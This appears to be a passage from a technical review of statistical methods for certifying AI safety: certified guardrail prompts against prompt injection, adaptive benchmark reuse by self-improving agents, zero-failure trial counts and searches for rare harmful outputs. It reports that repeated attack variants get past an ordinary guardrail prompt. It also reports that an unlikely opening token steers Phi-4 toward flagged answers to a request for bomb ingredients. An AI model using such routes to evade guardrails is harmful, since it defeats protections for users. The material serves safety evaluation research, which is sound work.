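SAFER then filters unreliable answers out of each set, with a second target β for the share of questions that lose all their acceptable answers. In one test with β at 10%, filtering cut the average set from 7.9 answers to 5.5. The paper claims that the combined failure rate stays within α + β − αβ, where α is the first target, with probability 1 − δ over calibration sets. This seems too strong, because the filtering step controls its failure rate only on average over calibration sets, and the rate can exceed β for more than 5% of them. The results fit this reading. On TriviaQA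 with both targets at 5%, one model's failure rate was 8.9% with a reported spread of 1.3 points, and the combined limit was 9.75%. Individual splits probably exceeded the limit quite often, though some of that would be noise in the test half.

### Certified guardrail prompts

Jawad and colleagues build a guardrail, which detects malicious requests, by giving written instructions to a general-purpose language model. They search for instructions that let through as much harmless traffic as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks below a limit. Instructions have no natural order, so the fixed-order rule is of little use here.

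Their first method, CPS, generates 20 candidate prompts from training data and tests all of them on a separate certification set. It applies the Bonferroni correction to the Clopper-Pearson bounds, dividing the total error level of 10% equally so that each prompt is tested at 0.5%. Among the prompts that pass, it chooses the one that lets through the largest number of harmless inputs. On the smallest prompt-injection dataset, Deepset, the certification set has 149 attacks. To certify a limit of 10%, a prompt can miss at most 5 of them, while a single prompt tested at the full 10% error level could miss 9. CPS found no prompt that passed at this limit on Deepset with either of the two models tested as judges.

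The second method, CRISP, rewrites prompts in response to their certification results. The Bonferroni argument then no longer applies, because it requires a list of candidates fixed before anyone looks at the certification data. CRISP therefore limits the information the search receives. It first computes a bound from the training data, and if that bound is above the limit, it rejects the prompt without using the certification set. Otherwise, it also computes the certification bound. If the training bound is higher, the search receives only the training bound. If not, the search receives a rounded estimate from the certification set, which counts against a budget. The search stops when the budget runs out.

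Jawad and colleagues tried both methods on all 12 combinations of two judge models, two prompt-injection datasets and three limits. CPS certified a prompt in 8 combinations and CRISP in all 12, and no certified prompt exceeded its limit on the test data. But CRISP did worse on BIPIA, a dataset of attacks hidden in documents, when GPT-4o mini was the judge and the limit was 10%. It let through only 58% of harmless inputs, while CPS let through 84%.

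They also repeated CRISP on 50 random re-splits of BIPIA. At a 20% limit, it certified a prompt in 49 re-splits, and all 49 stayed within the limit on test data. At a 30% limit, it certified a prompt in all 50, and all 50 stayed within the limit. The average missed-attack rates were only 9% at the 20% limit and 15% at the 30% limit, which suggests the procedure is quite conservative. The re-splits came from one pool of examples, so they are weaker evidence than 50 independent datasets.

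The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who sends many versions of one attack until one gets through. In a separate experiment with up to 100 versions of each attack, CRISP's prompt for the 10% limit let through at most 7% of the attacks, while a prompt from GEPA, an ordinary prompt optimizer, let through 80%. But the experiment used only 30 attacks, and two successes in 30 give an upper bound of 19.5%, so the experiment doesn't show that the rate for CRISP's prompt under repeated attempts is below 10%.

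### Agents that reuse a benchmark

Some AI agents improve their own code or settings by proposing changes, testing them on a benchmark and keeping the ones that score better. Each new proposal depends on earlier results from the same benchmark. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this dependence by counting every sequence of decisions the agent could have seen.

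In their method, REUSE, the agent proposes K changes in each round and learns only which change, if any, the evaluator accepted. It never sees a score. Imagine fixing a possible history of decisions, such as "nothing accepted in round 1, the third change accepted in round 2". The agent's next proposals are then determined without any further information from the benchmark, so an ordinary test of them is valid. The evaluator doesn't know in advance which history will occur, so she divides the error level among all of them. At round t, after p accepted changes, there are $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ possible histories, and each comparison gets

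$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\delta}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}.$$

These shares sum to at most δ over all rounds, histories and proposals, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted change is a real improvement on the wider population of tasks. For pass/fail tasks, the test looks only at tasks where the old and new systems had different results, and uses the binomial distribution to compute how often a fair coin would give the new system at least that many wins.

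With δ = 0.05 and eight proposals per round, each comparison's share falls from 0.16% in the first round to about 4 parts in 10¹⁶ in round 100 after three accepted changes. But the improvement needed grows only with the square root of the logarithm of one over the share. If the two systems differ on 1,000 of 10,000 tasks, Sun and colleagues' formula gives a smallest reliably detectable improvement of about 1.2 percentage points in the first round and 2.7 in round 100.

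Sun and colleagues had a small language model propose changes to a program that classifies forest cover. The model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and the evaluator tested them on a benchmark of either 2,000 or 10,000 examples. They repeated the experiment with 30 random seeds and counted an accepted change as false if it brought no improvement on 50,000 separate examples.

| Method, with 2,000 benchmark examples | Accepted changes per run | False ones in 30 runs | Final improvement in points |
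|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the best score | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Test each change at 5% | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Divide 5% by all 1,600 comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

REUSE therefore gained as much as accepting the best score, without the false changes. The experiment shows less clearly whether the correction for adaptive proposals was necessary, since dividing by 1,600 doesn't account for them and also led to no false changes. With 10,000 examples, that method gained almost as much as REUSE, 6.90 points compared with 7.19. Thirty runs are also too few to verify the guarantee. If none of the 30 has a false change, the Clopper-Pearson bound on the chance of one in a run is 9.5%, and getting the bound below 5% would take 59 runs without one.

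Counting histories also gives a simple rule for safety tests. Suppose a laboratory may submit up to 20 versions of a model to a hidden set of 100 randomly drawn prompts. It learns only whether each version passed or failed, revises the model after each fail, and stops at the first pass. Before the first pass, the only possible history is a run of fails, so the laboratory's next submission can't depend on the hidden prompts in any other way. Dividing δ by 20 is therefore enough, even though the laboratory responds to every result, and a version with no failures gets the same bound of 5.8% as before. If the laboratory also learns the number of failures, each report could take up to 101 values, and the third submission could be any of about 10,000 models.

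## How many trials a safety claim needs

An evaluator who is planning a test works backwards. She starts from the limit she wants to claim and asks how many trials would support it. Suppose the claim is that R is at most ε, and she expects no failures. The zero-failure bound is at most ε if a system that fails at rate ε would pass all n trials with probability at most δ:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le \delta \;\Longrightarrow\; n \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

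(Both logarithms are negative, so dividing by the second reverses the inequality.) For a limit of 0.1% and δ = 0.05, this is 2.9957/0.0010005, or 2,994.2, so she needs 2,995 trials. The table also gives the number of trials she needs if she allows one or two failures, all at 95% confidence.

| Limit on R | No failures | At most one | At most two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
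| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

A limit ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. Allowing one failure adds 58% to the number of trials, and allowing two slightly more than doubles it. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% adds less than allowing one failure does. For a limit of 0.1%, 99% confidence requires 4,603 trials without a failure, 54% more than 95% confidence.

When ε is small, n is about 3/ε, which is a rearrangement of the earlier approximation for the bound, 3/n. Doctors know this approximation as the rule of three, from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* One of their examples, repeated in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002), has no events in 167 cases and a limit of 1.8%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues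 recommended the rule to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, provided the series has more than 30 patients. The rule gives 10% for 30 patients, where the exact bound is 9.5%, and 30% for 10 patients, where the exact bound is 25.9%.

### The chance that a good system passes

These trial numbers limit the risk of passing a bad system. They do nothing about the opposite risk, that a good system fails the test. Suppose R is 0.05%, half the limit of 0.1%. The system passes 2,995 trials without a failure only

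$$0.9995^{2995} = 22\%$$

of the time, so a laboratory whose system is twice as good as it needs to be will fail this test in nearly four attempts out of five.

If the true failure rate R is a fraction f of the limit, the chance of passing a zero-failure test is about δ^f, whatever the limit is. With δ = 0.05, a system whose R is half the limit passes about 22% of the time (√0.05). To pass 90% of the time, R has to be about 1/28 of the limit.

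Running more trials and allowing some failures helps a lot. Each row below describes a test with at most a 5% chance of passing a system whose failure rate is above the 0.1% limit.

| Failures allowed | Trials | Chance of passing if R = 0.05% | Chance of passing if R = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 10,511 | 57% | 99.9% |
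| 10 | 16,959 | 77% | almost 100% |
| 17 | about 25,500 | 90% | almost 100% |

If the system's real failure rate, R, is a tenth of the limit, allowing one failure seems well worth the extra trials. If R is half the limit, a 90% chance of passing takes more than eight times as many trials as the zero-failure test. Larger tests distinguish the two rates better because a count of failures varies less, relative to its average, when the average is high. In the zero-failure test, the expected count is three at the limit and one and a half at R, which is too small a difference to separate the two rates reliably.

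The evaluator has to choose a row before the test. If she runs 2,995 trials, sees one failure and adds another 1,747, she has checked the results twice, which raises the chance of a false pass. She needs a rough idea of R to choose well, perhaps from a pilot test whose results she leaves out of the final count. If the pilot suggests that R is just under the limit, improving the system may be better than running a bigger test.

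### From a rate per use to a deployment

A 0.1% limit on the failure rate still allows a thousand expected failures over a million uses. That may be acceptable if each failure is a clumsy refusal, which is only a nuisance, but a thousand usable sets of instructions for a weapon would be a catastrophe.

The limit ε should therefore be based on the number of failures that people could tolerate over the whole deployment. If the expected number over a million uses must be at most one, ε is one in a million, and the test needs about 3 million clean trials, meaning trials with no failures. Claiming at most a 10% chance of any failure in those million uses takes about 28 million clean trials. In general, a clean test of n trials is consistent with up to about three expected failures in the next n uses, so a test much smaller than the deployment can't rule out failures in the deployment.

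Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement that a critical aircraft system have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. At that rate, the probability of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years is about 0.1, and each aircraft is likely to have many critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini consider the requirement reasonable but doubt that anyone could show that a system meets it.

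### Why testing alone cannot establish very low rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) at NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system whose required failure probability is 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission. The mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so one unit would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. Ten thousand units running side by side would still take 114 years. The exact bound gives a similar answer, since supporting the claim requires 3 billion missions without a failure, or 30 billion hours.

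Butler and Finelli then looked for ways around the problem, including the reliability growth model, which predicts a program's failure rate from how quickly the rate has fallen as programmers removed bugs. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, the failure probability of one program fell from 98% per input after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that reaching the required rate would take 23 repairs. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second.

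Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so later repairs improve the program less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the evaluator needs a long run without failures to be confident that it hasn't. The same applies when a laboratory retrains a language model after a failed test, because the retrained model has a new R and the old trials don't count towards its bound.

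The other way to avoid running so many trials was redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system uses the majority's answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, and the system handles one input per second, the majority fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ in an hour. Without independence, that probability could be as high as about 1%. An evaluator who wanted to establish independence by experiment would have to measure how often two versions fail together, and that rate is as low as the one she wants to claim. Butler and Finelli imagine a system in which double failures happen once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely show none, and anyone who then assumed independence could understate the failure rate by a factor of about 300. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million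 inputs and found far more shared failures than independence predicts.

Butler and Finelli acknowledge an exception to this argument. Testing can run much faster than real time if a system handles few inputs in use and each takes little time to test. At one input a day in use and a tenth of a second per test, their million years shrink to 1.3 years. The exception partly applies to language models, because many copies can answer prompts at once, and a few million trials may well be feasible. But a person or program also has to judge every answer. Looking back on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. They added that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the judge of the results are trustworthy.

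### Replies from prior evidence

A Bayesian can object that the evaluator usually has prior evidence, such as test results from an earlier version of the system or knowledge of how it works. A beta prior expresses this evidence as a number of trials. With a Beta(1, b) prior, the 95% upper posterior limit on the failure rate equals the Clopper-Pearson bound for a test with b additional failure-free trials. If earlier evidence justifies a Beta(1, 2000) prior, the evaluator needs only 995 new failure-free trials, instead of 2,995, to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

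This prior substantially reduces the number of new trials needed, but its 2,000 trials' worth of evidence needs a source. If the evidence comes from tests of an earlier version, counting those tests in full assumes that the new version is no worse. The Clopper-Pearson coverage guarantee also no longer applies, so the accuracy of the limit depends on the prior.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* nevertheless argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Priors meant to represent no information can give conflicting results when there are no failures, and a deliberately high limit can mislead anyone who uses it in a further calculation. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly objects to the rule of three because its pessimistic estimates compound when someone combines several risks.

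When every part of a system passes its tests without a failure, an evaluator can get a much tighter bound on the total failure rate by bounding it directly than by adding separate bounds for each part. Suppose a system has ten parts, each with no failures in 3,000 separate trials. Each part's 95% upper bound is about 0.1%, so adding the ten bounds gives 1% for the chance that at least one part fails. But if the ten rates really added up to 1%, the chance of no failures in all 30,000 trials would be about one in ten trillion. The direct bound is exact and needs no prior. The probability that all ten tests are clean is at most e^(−3,000s), where s is the sum of the ten rates. This is below 5% once s exceeds 0.1%, so a rule that reports an upper bound of 0.1% when all ten tests are clean, and makes no claim otherwise, keeps its 95% guarantee.

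Another kind of prior evidence concerns whether a system has any faults at all. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 2011 that recommended development practice mostly aims to avoid or remove bugs, so following it is evidence that a program might be perfect but not direct evidence for any particular failure rate above zero. Suppose the evaluator gives a 50% probability to a rate of exactly zero and makes no assumption about the rest. She still needs 2,943 failure-free trials before she can be 95% sure that R is at most 0.1%. If she instead gives a rate of zero a 90% probability, she needs 747. The prior therefore reduces the number of trials only slightly unless she was already nearly convinced that the rate was zero. But even with the 50% prior, she can say that the system has at least a 50% probability of never failing, however many times people use it. No bound from testing alone could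 support that claim, because a system that failed at the 0.1% limit would be practically certain to fail within a million uses.

A language model that samples its words is almost certainly not perfect, and Nazeri and colleagues note that its probability of a harmful answer is rarely exactly zero. A short program that checks the model's output might conceivably be perfect, so evidence of perfection helps more with simple safeguards of this kind than with the model itself.

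### Structured safety arguments

Engineers often combine test results with other evidence in a safety case, a written argument that links the evidence to the claim. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini accepted that combining evidence supports stronger claims than testing alone, but found that these claims still fell short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. Compliance with a standard doesn't provide the missing support. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing of software at its strictest safety level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that another part of the standard recognizes how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini called it astonishing that users of the standard still didn't agree on what its recommended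 practices entitled them to claim.

Littlewood and Strigini want a safety argument to state how confident anyone can be in its claim, including doubts about its assumptions, even if the answer is embarrassing. They reject the view that design faults should not be quantified because the numbers invite self-delusion. They also reject the view that, because testing to 10⁻⁹ is impossible, systems should be certified without demonstrating that they meet that figure. Others often attribute to them a fixed limit on what engineers can show, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, but they deny having set one. The limit depends on the system and the evidence that can be collected about it.

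If the evidence supports only a weaker claim, they suggest that society could set a less strict requirement, at least early in a system's life, and treat this openly as a decision about acceptable risk. This seems more honest than overstating the claim to meet the original requirement. For a language model, it could mean a limited release, which keeps the expected number of failures low while real use supplies more trials, as long as somebody checks the answers.

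### Trial counts for control policies

Exact certification is practical when the limit on the failure rate is moderate. GS and colleagues set a 5% limit for simulated robots and ran 10,000 episodes for each control policy at each noise setting. An episode counted as a failure if the robot didn't complete its task or exceeded its safety budget. For each policy, they split an overall error level of 10% equally among nine noise settings, so each bound had an error level of 1.1%.

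Only 2 of the 12 policies passed the noise-free test. Both were trained with TRPO-Lagrangian, a method that penalizes safety violations. The method's policy for the third task narrowly failed.

| Task (TRPO-Lagrangian policy, no noise) | Observed failure rate | Upper bound | Result at a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.81% | 1.04% | pass |
| Point Goal | 2.87% | 3.28% | pass |
| Car | 4.60% | 5.10% | fail |

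The Car policy failed its test but may still be a good system. With a single noise setting and the usual 5% error level, the bound would have been 4.96% and the policy would have passed. If its true failure rate is 4.60%, it needs more than 15,000 episodes for an even chance of passing at the stricter error level. The Point Goal policy passed comfortably, but it failed in 39% of episodes when sensor noise reached 5% of the measurement range. Noise-free trials would not have revealed this, however many were run.

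An appendix lists the trials needed to support a 5% limit at 90% confidence, including 45 with no failures, 306 with 10 and 2,275 with 100. These counts assume a single test at the full 10% error level, so they are too low for an evaluator testing nine noise settings. Splitting the error level equally among the settings raises the zero-failure requirement to 88 episodes per setting. The appendix also suggests adding episodes only while certification still looks feasible. This is safe for abandoning a hopeless test, but not for stopping at the first pass.

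Even 10,000 episodes without a failure would only lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.045% at the shared error level. Simulation makes it easy to run enough episodes to support a 5% limit and feasible to run enough for a 0.1% limit, but the aviation requirement would take far more than is practical.

### Lower bounds from likely harmful answers

Nazeri and colleagues study rare failures by seeking a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. Clopper-Pearson can't supply a useful one when a test finds no failures, because its lower limit is then zero.

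Their method uses the model's output probabilities, which a count of failures leaves out. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token. The tree is far too large to explore fully, but the summed probability of the harmful branches a search finds is a lower bound on the total probability of a harmful answer. The search can stop following a branch at its first harmful passage, because the method treats every continuation as harmful too.

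To find harmful branches quickly, Nazeri and colleagues collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt and take the difference between the model's average internal activations on the two sets. This gives a direction associated with harm. At each step, the search expands the branch with the best combined score for probability and alignment with that direction. If the direction is poor, the search finds less harm, but what it finds still counts in full toward the bound. The bound therefore doesn't depend on a theory of how the model represents harm. Given the labels, it is also certain to hold, whereas a confidence bound can be wrong in a small share of tests.

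The experiments gave each method a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. They used five temperatures and limited the model to its 10 or 20 most likely tokens. Plain sampling found no harmful answer for any of the four prompts below. The table shows the largest lower bound for each prompt and the Clopper-Pearson interval at the same settings.

| Model and request | Clopper-Pearson 95% interval | Largest lower bound from the search |
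|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, ingredients of nitroglycerin for peaceful use | 0 to 28.4% | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ingredients of nitroglycerin for a bomb | 0 to 4.9% | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | 0 to 9.2% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ways to rob a bank | 0 to 10.0% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

With the small budget, plain sampling produces few complete answers. An upper limit of 28.4% corresponds to only 11, and one of 4.9% to about 73. Still, if the true rate for the bomb request were no higher than its lower bound, plain sampling would need about 5 million answers for a 95% chance of producing a harmful one. The search also produces harmful answers that developers can use in further training. With Phi-4, it found an unlikely opening token that leads to flagged answers whenever the model samples it.

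For the first three prompts, "harmful" means only that the answer contains one of three listed terms. Some flagged Wi-Fi answers warn that breaking in is illegal before naming a program, so a human judge might well have counted fewer failures.

A lower bound can show that a model is unsafe, but it can't certify that a model is safe. For the Phi-4 prompt, the search and the 11 clean answers are compatible with a true probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ or 20%. A tiny lower bound may mean that harmful answers are rare or that the search covered the wrong places. At the lowest temperature, the search found no harmful answers for Phi-4 and returned a bound of zero, which isn't evidence of safety either. Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful answers they found that the model can't be certified as safe, but that follows only if safety means harm must be impossible. If the limit were one in a million,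 a lower bound of 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ wouldn't show that the model exceeds it.

The tree could in principle also give an upper bound, equal to one minus the total probability of the complete answers the search has found harmless. But a model usually has so many harmless answers that any feasible search covers only a small fraction of them, so the upper bound would stay close to 100%.

### Importance sampling and extrapolation

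Importance sampling estimates a rare failure rate by making the failures common. Nazeri and colleagues describe a method by Angell and colleagues (2026) that draws answers from unsafe versions of a language model. The method weights each harmful answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the real model gives a certain answer once in a million times and the unsafe model once in ten, the weight is 0.00001. The weighted average equals the true rate in expectation, provided the unsafe model can produce every harmful answer that the real one can. A thousand draws can estimate a rate of one in a million quite precisely, whereas a thousand draws from the real model would almost certainly include no failures.

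The evaluator loses the guaranteed upper bound, because the weighted results are no longer passes and failures, so Clopper-Pearson doesn't apply. Suppose the real model gives a second kind of harmful answer once in 10,000 times, and the unsafe model gives it only once in a million. A thousand draws from the unsafe model will miss it 99.9% of the time. The estimate will then be about 100 times too low, and nothing in the results will reveal the error. The estimate is still right on average, because in the rare cases when the second kind appears, its weight of 100 makes the estimate far too high.

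She can restore a guarantee by drawing half the answers from the real model, which keeps every weight at 2 or below. But if no harmful answer appears, the guaranteed upper limit is then about 6/n, twice as high as with plain sampling. Any sampling model that differs from the real one has this problem, because it produces some answers less often than the real model does, and the failures could be among them. Importance sampling gives a better estimate when the evaluator knows roughly where the failures are, but a guaranteed upper bound has to allow for her being wrong about that.

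Extrapolation gives up more, because its estimate needn't even be right on average. The evaluator measures something observable in a small sample, such as how the riskiest prompts compare with the rest, fits a curve to it and extends the curve to a million prompts. The estimate depends on the curve keeping its shape beyond the data. If a particular phrase makes the model fail and appears in one prompt in 100,000, a sample of 1,000 prompts will probably not contain it, so the fitted curve won't reflect it. Jones and colleagues (2025) and Wu and Hilton (2025) study rare outputs and estimate harm over prompts from datasets. Nazeri and colleagues object that neither paper offers a guarantee.

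| Method | Result | What holds without further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling with Clopper-Pearson | upper and lower confidence limits | the chosen coverage, given independent trials |
| Tree search | lower bound for one prompt | certainty, given correct labels |
| Importance sampling | estimate | correct on average, if the draws can reach every failure |
| Extrapolation | estimate or forecast | nothing beyond the observed range |

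Forecasts are still useful for deciding which risks deserve a larger test, and a laboratory can check some of them. For example, it can use results from 1,000 prompts to predict the results from 100,000, then run the 100,000 and compare. But it can't check forecasts about failures too rare to observe, which is where forecasts are most needed. Butler and Finelli made this point about models of shared software faults, which experiments can refute where failures are frequent enough to observe but can't confirm where failures are too rare to appear.
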